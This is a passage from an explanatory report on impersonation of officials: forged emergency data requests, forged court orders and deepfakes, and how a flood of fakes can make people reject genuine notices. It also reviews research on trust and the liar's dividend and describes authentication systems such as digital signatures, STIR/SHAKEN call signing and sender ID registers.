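Emergency data requests are especially easy to abuse. American police normally need a warrant or another legal order to obtain a customer's private data, but in a life-or-death emergency they can ask a company to hand it over without one. No judge reviews these requests, so the system depends on trust between companies and the police, as Biometric Update's *FBI issues warning about fake emergency data requests used to acquire PII* explains. A company that stops to check may also delay the rescue of someone in real danger. Another difficulty is that the United States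 has about 18,000 police organisations, according to Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022). Hackers broke into police e-mail accounts and used them to obtain customer data from mobile providers, internet companies and social media platforms.

Some criminals have made a business of forging legal requests. In April 2021 "Everlynn", the teenage British founder of a hacking group, advertised a "Warrant/subpoena service" on a crime forum, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). In 2023 American prosecutors charged two men with hacking an online Drug Enforcement Administration portal, and alleged that both belonged to a larger group that used false emergency requests to threaten and extort people. TechSpot reports that by 2024 one seller offered lessons in forging such requests for $100, and another claimed to control government e-mail credentials from more than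 25 countries. heise online's *Targeting user data* reports that criminals in Germany have tried a similar trick on the police.

Checking the details can expose a forgery, but companies do not always check. The EFF, an American digital rights group, describes an impostor who got a company to accept a false search warrant. He had named a police officer who did not exist in that department, left out a form his state requires, and written from an ordinary Proton Mail account. Any one of these errors should have stopped him. In March 2024 PayPal rejected a false request about a supposed child-trafficking case, even though the sender had included a plausible case number and legal code. The FBI points out that such details, which forgers add to look convincing, also give a company something to verify.

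A forged request sent from a hacked police account is harder to detect, because it comes from the department's own address. The company then has to check by calling the department on a number it found independently. Even a perfect forgery creates no legal duty to act, since no officer or judge issued it. But once the company has sent out someone's address or messages, it cannot undo the disclosure.

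These published cases mostly concern personal data, though a forged order could also make a bank freeze an account or release money. The Ambala gang sent its false freeze order only to the Sachdevas. If the gang had sent it to their bank instead, an employee could have asked the Enforcement Directorate whether the case existed.

None of this required generative AI. Everlynn's advertisement appeared more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. A language model could now write a more convincing warrant, but the forger would still need access to a police account, which probably does more to persuade a company than the wording.

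### False officials working for a state

A government may use a false order to suppress material rather than to get money. OpenAI's February 2026 account of "cyber special operations" describes status reports in which a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement quoted a security official on one such attempt. According to the official, operators had forged documents from an American county court and shown them to an unnamed social media platform, hoping that it would take down the target's material. The official said that they had not carried the attempt through to the end but that it showed potential.

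The same user described operators who posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. The First Amendment protects most political speech in the United States, but someone whose right to stay depends on immigration officers may be unwilling to rely on that protection. The threat would succeed if the dissident stopped speaking, so the operators did not need a payment or a signature.

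OpenAI took both claims from the user's own drafts and could not confirm either. The user may have exaggerated, but outside reporting supports some of their other claims. For example, the user described spreading a false obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. This makes the claim about forged court papers more credible but does not prove that the papers existed.

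There is no evidence that AI helped with the forged county court papers or the impersonation of immigration officials. ChatGPT only edited the reports, and nothing links the staff's own AI models to either act. The user once suggested that AI-generated "screenshots" had accompanied false complaints to platforms about dissidents' accounts, which is a separate tactic.

### Invented recordings of officials

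Some fabrications are meant to change what people think of officials. The best-documented judicial case concerns Lauren Peffer, who was running for a county court seat in Broward County, Florida, in 2024. While seeking the South Florida Sun Sentinel's endorsement, she told the newspaper that recent revelations had exposed an "image crisis" in the state's judiciary. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida judge is accused of sharing 'objectively unrealistic' fake recording*, she had cited a book she had never read. When the editorial board questioned her, she gave it a recording she had not fully reviewed.

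The 18-minute recording purported to capture senior Florida judges, including two justices of the state's Supreme Court, discussing a salacious e-book. Peffer won the seat. The Florida Judicial Qualifications Commission's *Notice of Formal Charges* (2025) opened disciplinary proceedings against her in May 2025, and at a hearing that December she admitted serious mistakes and expressed remorse. The hearing panel found that someone had fabricated the audio, probably with generative AI. Hoodline's *Deepfake Firestorm Puts Broward Judge on Brink of 30 Day Bench Ban* (2026) reports that the panel recommended a 30-day suspension, a public reprimand and a $10,000 fine. The Florida Supreme Court makes the final decision.

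The panel faulted Peffer for failing to check the material, according to the legal blog Abusive Discretion. The amended charges, quoted by LexBlog, went further and accused her of eroding public confidence in the courts. In *Answer to Formal Charges*, Peffer denied having a "win at all costs" attitude and described herself as a first-time candidate. The claim about public confidence is hard to assess because she sent the recording to journalists who were already questioning her. If the recording was as unrealistic as the charges suggested, its credibility probably rested mainly on the word of a lawyer running for judge.

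Forgers have also issued commands using deepfakes of officials. In March 2022 hackers posted a deepfake on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. Zelenskyy denied it the same day in a video of his own. In Florida, the panel did not find the recording fake until more than a year after Peffer had given it to the newspaper.

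## Whether fakes make people disbelieve genuine officials

Nearly all the victims described so far treated a fake as genuine, a mistake called false acceptance. False rejection, which is treating a genuine message as fake, is much harder to see. Someone who loses her savings to a fake judge may go to the police, but someone who deletes a real summons because it looks like a scam files no complaint, and the court knows only that he did not appear.

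A flood of fakes could lead careful people to ignore real officials, because any given contact becomes more likely to be fake. Few researchers have measured whether this happens, so much of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as whether fraud victims trust other people less and whether viewers can recognise a real photograph.

### Why it can make sense to ignore everything

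In an invented example, the households in one district receive 200 genuine official notices a month and 50 fakes that look exactly like them, so a notice has an 80 percent chance of being genuine. Ignoring a genuine notice costs the recipient $300 on average, perhaps in late fees or a lost benefit, and obeying a fake costs $1,200.

When 80 percent of notices are genuine, someone who obeys every notice loses $1,200 on each of the 20 percent that are fake, an average of $240 per notice. Someone who ignores every notice also loses an average of $240, because each genuine notice ignored costs $300. The reader therefore has no reason to prefer obeying to ignoring. If the number of fakes rises to 800 while the number of genuine notices stays at 200, only 20 percent of notices are genuine. Obeying then costs an average of $960 per notice and ignoring costs $60, so a sensible reader ignores them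 all, including the 200 genuine ones.

| Invented example | 10 fakes | 50 fakes | 800 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine notices | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of notices that are genuine | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Average cost of obeying a notice | $57 | $240 | $960 |
| Average cost of ignoring a notice | $286 | $240 | $60 |
| Most that a reliable check is worth | $57 | $240 | $60 |

The reader could also check whether a notice is genuine, for example by phoning the court. A check that always gives the right answer saves whatever the reader would otherwise have lost, so it is worth up to $240 per notice when there are 50 fakes but only $60 when there are 800. As fakes multiply, only the cheapest checks are worthwhile. Checking is also worth little when fakes are rare, because a reader who obeys every notice will seldom go wrong. Suppose that a trip to the courthouse costs $100 in lost pay and a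 phone call costs $20 in time. The trip is worthwhile only when there are between about 19 and 400 fakes, whereas the call remains worthwhile until there are 2,800.

Checking every notice in the district would save $60,000 whether there were 50 fakes or 800, but with 800 people would have to make 1,000 checks instead of 250.

The break-even share of genuine notices equals the cost of obeying a fake divided by the sum of both costs, here $1,200 out of $1,500. If ignoring a genuine notice cost $4,800 instead of $300, the break-even share would be 20 percent, and the reader would still be undecided after the flood of fakes. This may be one reason why forgers threaten people with prison or a suspended licence, since a threat raises the apparent cost of doing nothing. People would probably also give up on mild official messages, such as a reminder about a benefit or a vaccination, long before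 they ignored a warrant.

Unlike the reader in the example, real readers can use what they know about themselves, so a person who does not drive can dismiss a traffic fine at once. They also have to guess the share of fakes from their own experience and the news. If everyone ignored the notices, the fraud would stop making money, but a mass text costs so little to send that a few victims can keep it profitable.

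The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in a 1970 article on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw them and the average gets worse. A court must still contact people, but if it switches from texts back to the post, the share of genuine texts falls further. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal can solve such a problem. Employers can use education to judge a worker's ability, for example, only if able workers can obtain it with less money or effort than others. An official seal worked in this way when forging one required an engraver, but with image generators, a picture of a seal costs a forger almost no more than it costs the institution.

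Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, extends this reasoning to digital evidence in general. Many institutions rely on proofs that were informative because they were hard to fabricate. Once fabrication is easy, people may rationally discount digital evidence altogether, and everyone needs extra effort to establish who said what, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". The argument is theoretical. In the fraudulent Arup video call, one of the incidents Ferrara collects, an employee made the opposite error of believing a fake.

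### Warnings about whole channels

Official warnings can make people doubt genuine officials, just as a flood of fakes can, because people come to expect fewer messages to be genuine. HOT FM's *Scam and Spam Calls on the Rise in Texarkana* (2026) relays advice from officials not to answer calls from unfamiliar numbers, but hospitals, benefits offices and detectives usually call from numbers the recipient doesn't know. The officials also told people who were unsure to hang up and call back on a trusted number, which doesn't help those who never answer.

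The FTC gives a narrower warning, reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). It tells people to ignore calls, texts and e-mails that threaten to arrest them for missing jury duty, and explains that real officers never text or e-mail an arrest warrant. If no genuine official sends a certain kind of message, people can ignore all such messages without missing a genuine one. "Never Ever", a campaign for older Americans run by the US Department of Health and Human Services with private partners, uses the same principle. According to Government Executive's *Scammers are making the government harder to trust*, the campaign tells them that the government never demands payment by gift card, wire transfer, cryptocurrency or payment app, and never threatens to suspend benefits unless somebody pays immediately.

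Such rules work only while agencies follow them. India's Supreme Court protected one such rule by refusing to let the police send notices to appear over WhatsApp. Colorado courts text people reminders of their hearings, so a rule that courts never send texts would be false there, and anyone who believed it might miss a hearing.

Telling people to verify suspicious calls does less harm than telling them to ignore them, provided that verifying is easy. The U.S. Marshals Service recommends phoning the clerk of the federal district court to verify a suspicious call. This is nearly free, but the person has to find the right number and reach the office during working hours, perhaps soon after someone has threatened to arrest her.

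### Trust in an institution and trust in a channel

The reader who throws away all 1,000 notices may think highly of the court and only doubt that the notices come from it. Trust in an institution is a belief about how it behaves, for example whether its judges are fair. Trust in a channel is a belief about who is likely to be at the other end of a call or text. A survey question about confidence in the courts could therefore miss a collapse in people's trust in text messages. The remedies also differ, because a court whose texts nobody believes can send a letter or an officer, while a court that people think is corrupt has the same problem however it contacts them.

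DeLiema, Robb and Wendel (2022), in *Enhancing Trust in the Social Security Administration and E-Government*, investigated whether people who have encountered fraud trust genuine government communications less. Impostors often pose as the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits. In a telephone survey the researchers cite, 46 percent of American adults said they had been targeted by a Social Security scam in the last three months of 2020.

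The researchers asked two nationally representative samples of about 1,200 people each how much they trusted the Social Security Administration, the US government and interactions on the internet. To test behaviour, they also showed participants real and fake messages, including copies of existing websites with fraudulent changes, and counted how many of the real messages participants recognised as real.

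Past experience of fraud had no consistent relationship with trust. People trusted the internet less if they had encountered business impostors or lost money to fraud, but the other relationships between fraud and trust were not statistically significant. Fraud therefore seemed to affect people's trust in a channel more than their trust in the Social Security Administration. Loneliness and age predicted trust in the agency more clearly. People who scored high on a loneliness scale were significantly more likely to distrust it, and trust fell with age up to about 31, then rose.

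These results are weaker than they look. Of the 1,200 participants, 93 percent said that someone had tried to defraud them, which leaves only about 80 who reported no attempt. With a group that small, the research could have missed a moderate difference. The group who had lost money was similarly small, at 6 percent. The research also measured each person's trust only once, so it could not show whether fraud had lowered it. It dates from the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

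A panel study, which surveys the same people over several years, deals with some of these problems. *Trust No More?* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the China Family Panel Studies, a nationally representative survey, from 2012 to 2020 to estimate how the odds of trusting other people changed after fraud, controlling for demographic and socio-economic differences. Fraud victims had significantly lower trust in people in general for up to two years, after which their trust tended to recover.

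The recovery suggests that a single fraud does not make someone permanently suspicious. But families are surveyed only every two years, so the data can't show whether trust returned after six months or twenty, and Xia and colleagues call for more frequent data. The study also concerns victims, not the far larger number of people who receive fakes and ignore them. A victim who trusts strangers less may trust the police as much as before, or even more.

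The American and Chinese findings are compatible. If the effect of fraud on trust fades within two years, a survey of whether people have ever met a fraudster will mix those whose trust has recovered with those whose trust has not, and will tend to find little effect. Neither study covers people who face new attempts every week and so never get two years to recover.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, using a panel that Gallup recruits at random. Forty-one percent said they had experienced an attempted scam at least once a day during 2025. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an attempt, so the survey may include an unknown number of genuine messages mistaken for scams.

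One victim told Gallup that she was scammed when she tried to buy her daughter a necklace and earrings through a social media advertisement. She later found them on Etsy, an established marketplace, but was too afraid to buy them, so the genuine seller lost a sale. She did not mention distrusting Etsy in particular, and seems to have become afraid of buying such things online.

### How often people reject the real thing

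The clearest measurements of how often people mistake genuine material for fake come from photographs rather than official messages. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had six image generators produce a synthetic counterpart for each one. They then showed 136 adults with no forensic training 20 images each, half of them real, and asked whether each image was real or synthetic.

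Excluding the 5.4 percent of answers that were "unsure", participants wrongly rejected 35.8 percent of the real photographs and accepted 34.6 percent of the synthetic ones. They rejected at least 27.5 percent of the real images in each of the ten categories, and the rate was highest for receipts, at 51.3 percent. Receipts are also the closest category in the study to official documents, since viewers judge them mostly by printed text and layout. Participants caught a larger share of the fake receipts than of fakes overall, which suggests that they were more suspicious of receipts in general, rather than especially bad at telling real ones from fake.

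Close inspection did not seem to help. Participants were right 72.0 percent of the time on their fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6 percent of the time on the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. Tan and colleagues think people took longer on images that were harder to judge. Participants did not improve over the 20 images. They were right more often when they were more confident, with accuracy rising from about 30 percent at a confidence of 2 out of 7 to 82 percent at 7.

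Four AI models judged the same images and made the opposite error. They rejected no real photographs in 800 judgements, but they caught an average of only 5.9 percent of the fakes from the most difficult generator. Software like this would let through most of the best forgeries without causing false rejections.

The human figures probably overstate how often people reject real images in daily life. Tan and colleagues told participants in advance that some of the images might be synthetic, and half were. Participants also lost nothing by rejecting a real photograph. Outside a study, people may never ask whether an image is genuine. The results still fit the invented example, in that people who expect many fakes also reject a good deal of genuine material.

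People who expect a fake do not always disregard it, though. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Most of them still relied on the video when answering questions about the person's guilt, even when they said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that the way they framed the task contributed to this. If the result holds, the same person may act on a video she knows is fake and disbelieve a genuine receipt.

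### Whether training makes people too suspicious

People taught to reject every message would score perfectly on a test made up only of scams. To find out whether training makes people reject genuine messages, researchers have to include some in the test and count how many people accept them.

DeLiema and colleagues randomly assigned participants to interactive training, written tips with the same content, or unrelated reading about internet addiction. The interactive group judged whether e-mails and websites were real, then saw an overlay that explained what to look for. All participants took the test immediately afterwards. In the second sample, of 1,132 people, the interactive training raised accuracy by 8 percent from a baseline of 67 percent.

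Training improved the recognition of scams by 12 percent and of genuine messages by 4 percent, so it slightly reduced false rejections. The written tips mainly helped people to trust genuine messages. According to the abstract of *Enhancing Trust in the Social Security Administration and E-Government*, training had a bigger effect on government messages than on messages from companies such as Amazon.

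The training raised accuracy by 15 percent for e-mails but only 2.8 percent for websites, and not at all for letters, which it did not cover. Learning to read an e-mail header may not help someone judge a paper summons. Participants took the test straight after the lesson, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would remember a month later. The training also seemed to change behavior, since trained participants were more likely to open the e-mail headers and less likely to click on links.

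A larger trial in India, *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025), used a similar principle. It randomly assigned 3,000 people to a 15-minute mobile game about scammers' tricks, to ordinary awareness videos and tips, or to an unrelated game. In some of the scam game's scenarios, scammers pose as government representatives. The researchers measured the effect with a ten-item test of whether people can tell fraudulent scenarios from genuine ones, drawn from more than 40 storylines written in both versions. They planned a further test after 21 days. They cite two studies as evidence that this kind of training improves scam detection without harming trust. Both studies have authors from the team behind the Social Security experiment, so the evidence that training doesn't harm trust comes largely from one group of researchers.

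### The liar's dividend

The American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by calling genuine material fake once the public knows that fakes are common. An official filmed taking a bribe could claim that the film is a deepfake, and a defendant could, in principle, say the same of a recording of his own voice.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals misinformation, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read a reply in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another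 the politician blamed opponents. The comparison group learned that the politician had not responded.

Falsely denying a written report increased support for the politician. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who had read only the report opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who had also read a denial. Pooled across four of the experiments, the lie raised support by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and even supporters of the other party moved in the politician's favour. In the fifth experiment, 44 percent of the comparison group believed the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 percent of people who had read a denial. A fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain from lying.

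False denials mostly failed when the evidence was on video. Schiff and colleagues tested two kinds of denial in two experiments, and the only one of the four combinations that raised support was blaming opponents in the later experiment, in November 2022. One possible explanation is that more people knew about deepfakes by then. Only 8 percent of participants had never heard of them, down from 22 percent in early 2021. Another is that the later experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalty was running high. None of the denials generally reduced trust in the media, so people could doubt one report without thinking worse of the institutions that publish them.

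Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought Schiff and colleagues had dismissed video too soon, partly because participants already knew some of the clips. They showed 182 people, mostly German students, a genuine video of one of two little-known American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

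This experiment compared the lie with an apology in which the politician acknowledged the video, not with silence, so part of the gap may reflect the damage done by apologizing. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this, since readers' belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's total effect (0.20 of 1.22 points). Like Schiff and colleagues, they found no direct effect on trust in the media, although people who took the video for a deepfake trusted the media somewhat less.

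These experiments used single denials by American politicians. War gives people stronger reasons to want a video to be false. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, distinguishes two ways genuine footage comes to look fake. A politician may call it a deepfake to protect his reputation, or members of the public may decide for themselves that it is fake. A rumour that the paramilitary commander known as Hmedti had died spread partly through supporters of the army he was fighting and partly because some people were already inclined to believe it. Anyone who believed the rumour had a reason to dismiss genuine new footage of him as a deepfake.

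A denial can help in court even if no one believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander before the International Criminal Court who says that someone cloned his voice on a recording of an unlawful order. The judges may eventually reject the claim, but it can still delay the case, force an expensive dispute between experts and reduce the weight of the evidence. Judge Kolakowski faced a smaller version of this problem in California when she lacked the means to determine whether several exhibits were authentic.

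The size of the dividend depends on how common fakes are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend as the probability that a recording is not genuine, given that it has passed whatever check the viewer applies. Suppose that in the invented district, a detector catches 90 percent of fake notices and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. If there are 200 genuine notices and 50 fakes, 190 genuine notices and 5 fakes pass, so 97 percent of the notices that pass are genuine. With 800 fakes, 80 fakes pass and the genuine share falls to 70 percent. A person who wants to deny a real notice can then point to the 30 percent chance that a notice that passed the detector is fake.

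Seventy percent is also below the 80 percent needed to make obeying a notice worthwhile. So even with a detector that catches nine fakes in ten, the reader in the example would still do better to ignore every notice. A check with no errors would avoid this, so proof of origin may be more useful than software that looks for signs of forgery.

Someone who ignores a real summons can also benefit slightly from the liar's dividend, because "I thought it was a scam" is a more plausible excuse than it used to be. The experiments on politicians do not show how often people use this excuse or how often judges accept it.

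### When the caller really is the FBI

In January 2024 the FBI began Operation Level Up, in which agents look for people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, then e-mail and phone them to try to stop them from sending more money. One woman, whom news reports call Karen, got one of these e-mails before she had sent all the money she eventually lost. "When I first saw the email, I thought it was a scam," she told the Baltimore television station WMAR. She invested more than $3 million, and according to KOAA's *Crypto balances skyrocketed but cashing out was impossible*, she lost everything.

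Karen's rejection of a genuine e-mail had a measurable cost, and her example suggests that she should have checked it. Even if almost every e-mail claiming to be from the FBI were fake, phoning an FBI office would have taken little effort compared with the possible loss. However, besides being unsure who had written to her, she believed in her investment. In TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*, Julia MacBeth, a supervisory special agent, says that agents making such calls are "trying to disrupt everything that they believe is true". Karen's case does not show whether she disbelieved the e-mail because e-mails claiming to be from the FBI are often fake or because she did not want to hear what it said.

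According to FBI figures reported by NBC Miami, 76 percent of the roughly 4,323 victims the bureau had notified did not know that someone was defrauding them. Some of them presumably believed the agent at once, so the figure doesn't show how many thought the agent was an impostor.

Victims of investment fraud have good reason to be wary of such calls. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) describes an FBI alert from 20 July about criminals who, like the False Witness network, pose as the Internet Crime Complaint Center to people who have already lost money. The FBI said these criminals had begun to use AI-generated video of its officials and copies of the Center's website. Victims may therefore hear from both real and fake agents, and those who look for the Center online to check may land on a copy.

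Evidence about calls from health services and benefits offices is even more indirect. In the Chicago experiment by Yu and colleagues, most of the older people never responded to the invented federal agency. Had the agency been real, they would have missed a message about their benefits. But not answering is poor evidence of disbelief, since some people were probably out or ill, or did not open the letter.

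The same objection applies to the strongest published claim that Americans are losing faith in official messages. Caroline Melear of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in Government Executive that every unanswered official text and ignored call is a sign that people are "starting to tune out the government itself". She cites an 87 percent rise in government impersonation complaints to the FBI in 2025, which is good evidence that people meet more fakes. But she does not count the genuine messages they ignored, and some people may ignore a call from a tax office because they owe tax rather than because they suspect a scam.

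However, some behaviour suggests that many people still give official-looking messages the benefit of the doubt. The 200 or so people who went to the Denver courthouse in response to a fake summons took it seriously enough to give up a morning. A woman in her twenties told Gallup that she had hesitated to give her bank details on a fake car registration site, but went ahead "because this is the government website".

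### Other reasons why people distrust officials

DeLiema and colleagues note that trust in government has declined in the United States since the 1960s, and that by 2021 only about a quarter of Americans said they could trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Fakes cannot explain most of this decline, because it began before e-mail and long before anybody could generate a court summons. Researchers who find low trust and many fakes today have to rule out wars, scandals, party politics and people's own dealings with officials as causes before they can attribute the low trust to fakes.

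People's dealings with officials after a fraud may be particularly important to their trust in institutions. Tyler found that people judge an authority largely by whether it treats them fairly, and Shweta Arya said that Indian police officers blamed her when she reported her digital arrest. In Gallup's survey, 53 percent of victims who reported a scam were dissatisfied with the outcome and 30 percent were satisfied. Among those who went to federal authorities, 19 percent were satisfied, compared with 34 percent of those who went to their bank, although the federal figure is based on 59 cases. If these victims trust the government less, a genuine agency's disappointing response may be as much the cause as the original impostor.

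Low rates of reporting are not good evidence of distrust either. Only 13 percent of the scams in the survey were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but 65 percent of all adults said they would not know where to report a $5,000 loss. Of the victims who told nobody, 75 percent did not think reporting would get their money back and 58 percent were unsure where to go. These answers show that people cannot find the right agency or do not expect it to help, which is different from thinking its messages are fake. 82 percent of adults also said the government was doing too little to prevent scams. This is a criticism, but people who had given up on the government would be unlikely to ask it to do more.

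Scammers who pose as officials are also a minority. Fourteen percent of the victims in Gallup's survey said the scammer had pretended to be in government, politics or law enforcement. Fake technical support staff (19 percent) and bank employees (15 percent) were more common. Someone who stops answering unknown numbers because of fake technicians will also miss a call from the court, and the courts could do little about the cause.

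The fake court texts of 2026 offer a better test than any survey question, because courts already record missed hearings. Researchers could compare attendance before and after the texts arrived, in places that received many and places that received few. Within each place, they could separate people who got court reminders by text from those who got letters. If the fakes damaged trust in text messages, attendance should fall among people reminded by text and hold steady among those sent letters. A similar fall in both groups would point to declining trust in the court, or to something else that changed that spring.

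## How an official message can prove where it came from

Authentication checks who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, so it does not depend on spotting flaws in a forgery. It relies on something the forger lacks, such as a secret number or the right to send texts from a reserved code. A forger who uses an image generator to copy a court's seal perfectly still doesn't have the court's secret number.

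Telephone companies, courts and governments have built ways to check where a message came from for most of the channels that false officials use. Each check protects a single channel, so a gang whose texts arrive with a warning label can phone its victims or use WhatsApp instead.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Before signing, software reduces the document to a short number, the digest, which changes if someone edits even one character.

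A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest methods, shows how signing and checking work. Suppose a court publishes the numbers 33 and 3, keeps the number 7 secret, and wants to sign a summons whose digest, a number computed from its contents, is 4. Its software multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient's software multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096, divides by 33 and finds the remainder 4. It then computes the digest of the summons that arrived, and if this is also 4, the signature is valid. If a forger has changed the hearing date, the digest might be 9, and the check would fail. Anyone could work out the secret number in this example by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, but real systems replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, which no known method can factor in a reasonable time.

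A valid digital signature proves only that the signer holds a particular private key. A fraudster can create a pair of keys in seconds, publish the public key under the Supreme Court's name and sign false orders that pass the check. Someone therefore has to vouch that a public key belongs to the court. A certificate authority does this by signing a certificate, which links the key to a name. Phones and browsers come with a list of the authorities they accept.

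In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch certificate authority, DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that was used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates on its own websites and had to replace them in a hurry. The cryptography had worked as designed, but the company vouching for the keys had lost control of its systems.

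### Telephone calls

A caller can make a phone display someone else's number, which is called spoofing. To prevent it, American telephone companies sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the steps. The caller's company attaches a signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. The recipient's company checks the signature with the public key and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

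An A means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not verified that right. A C means that it has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came through an international gateway. To sign calls, a company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities, under rules set by an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA).

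Many calls lose their signatures on the way. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026), 44.9 percent of calls arrived with a signature and 29.7 percent with an A attestation. TransNexus thinks the losses come from older parts of the network that cannot carry the signature. According to the GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), 85 percent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5 percent of traffic between smaller ones, where fraudsters can hide.

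Other calls get a grade they should not have. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a deepfake of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in a primary. The FCC found that a company called Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 of these calls, although the caller had spoofed the number. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the right to use the number, and its signature made the calls look more trustworthy to every company that handled them.

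How often this happens is harder to establish. The FCC cites an industry figure that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A grade, but some of those grades may be correct, because a fraudster who rents a number has a right to use it. A better test is the American Bankers Association's analysis of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. An A on such a call must be wrong, but a B could be technically accurate, since it does not certify the caller's right to use the number.

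Expelling careless companies has proved difficult. After the FCC removed many providers from a database of approved companies, the governance body reviewed whether they should still be able to sign calls. According to STI-GA (2026), it identified 52 providers for possible removal but removed only a few. One obstacle was that a provider might have another valid filing in the database, perhaps under an affiliate's name.

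Even a correct A authenticates a number and not a person, as the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges. The FCC has proposed that companies send verified names as well. India has already ordered this. According to Kumar (2026), in *DoT directs telecom operators to roll out caller name display service*, companies had to start showing callers' names on 4G and newer networks from 1 November 2026. The names come from the companies' own customer records. Businesses may apply to show a preferred name if they can prove a right to it, for example with a trademark. Calls from abroad show the words "International Call", according to Kanchwala (2026), in *No More ‘Unknown Number’ Calls?*

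That label could be the most useful part of the scheme against callers in a Cambodian scam compound, since a Mumbai police officer should not be phoning from abroad. A personal name is harder to interpret, because a real officer using his own mobile would appear under his own name, and a gang using a borrowed SIM card would appear under the lender's. Scammers in Singapore have obtained local lines through hired individuals and shell companies, according to the police, who shut down more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines in 2025.

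A name saved in the recipient's contacts also overrides the displayed name, so a victim who saves a caller as "CBI officer" will see that name every time he rings. The Free Press Journal editorial *Government Mandates Mobile IDs In a CNAP* (2026) argued that the scheme still needs safeguards against spoofing and stronger enforcement. The scheme covers only ordinary phone calls, and in Mumbai the false officers moved to WhatsApp after the first call.

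A second approach, used in India, is to reserve a block of phone numbers. Banks, other financial firms and government bodies can use numbers beginning with 1600 for service calls. By November 2025, about 485 organisations had adopted more than 2,800 of these numbers, according to India's telephone regulator, TRAI (2025). That month, TRAI (2025) also issued a direction forbidding regulated financial firms to make service calls from any other number after set dates, even if the customer agrees.

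This ban matters more than the 1600 numbers because once banks cannot call from ordinary mobiles, a customer can safely hang up on any "bank" that calls from a ten-digit number. In August 2026, TRAI (2026) began a separate 1601 series for utilities and couriers, giving the companies 90 days to move. Telephone companies must verify each applicant and assign the numbers directly, without intermediaries. Including couriers is sensible because digital arrest scams often begin with a false claim about a parcel. The ban does not cover police officers, so a call from an ordinary mobile could still be part of a real investigation.

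### Text messages

The name at the top of a text message, called a sender ID, was originally whatever the sender chose. Phones group messages by this name, so a fake message labelled "myGov" could appear directly below genuine ones. Several governments now keep a sender ID register, which lists who may use each name, and telephone companies enforce it.

Singapore made it compulsory to register sender names, and since 31 January 2023 texts under unregistered names have carried the label "Likely-SCAM" (IMDA, *Enhanced measures against scam SMS*, 2023). The government also moved its own texts, more than 100 million a year, to the single name "gov.sg" (Hirdaramani, *Inside Singapore’s plan to tackle SMS fraud with a single sender ID*). People now need to remember only that name instead of the one each ministry used.

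Australia's register of sender names for text messages took effect on 1 July 2026. A telephone company must check that a customer has a legitimate reason to use a name, such as a matching business name or trademark, according to the Australian regulator's guidance (ACMA, 2025). The register held more than 17,000 names shortly before the launch (ACMA, *Some text messages to look different from 1 July*, 2026). Messages sent under unregistered names now arrive labelled "Unverified", and phones group them all in one thread.

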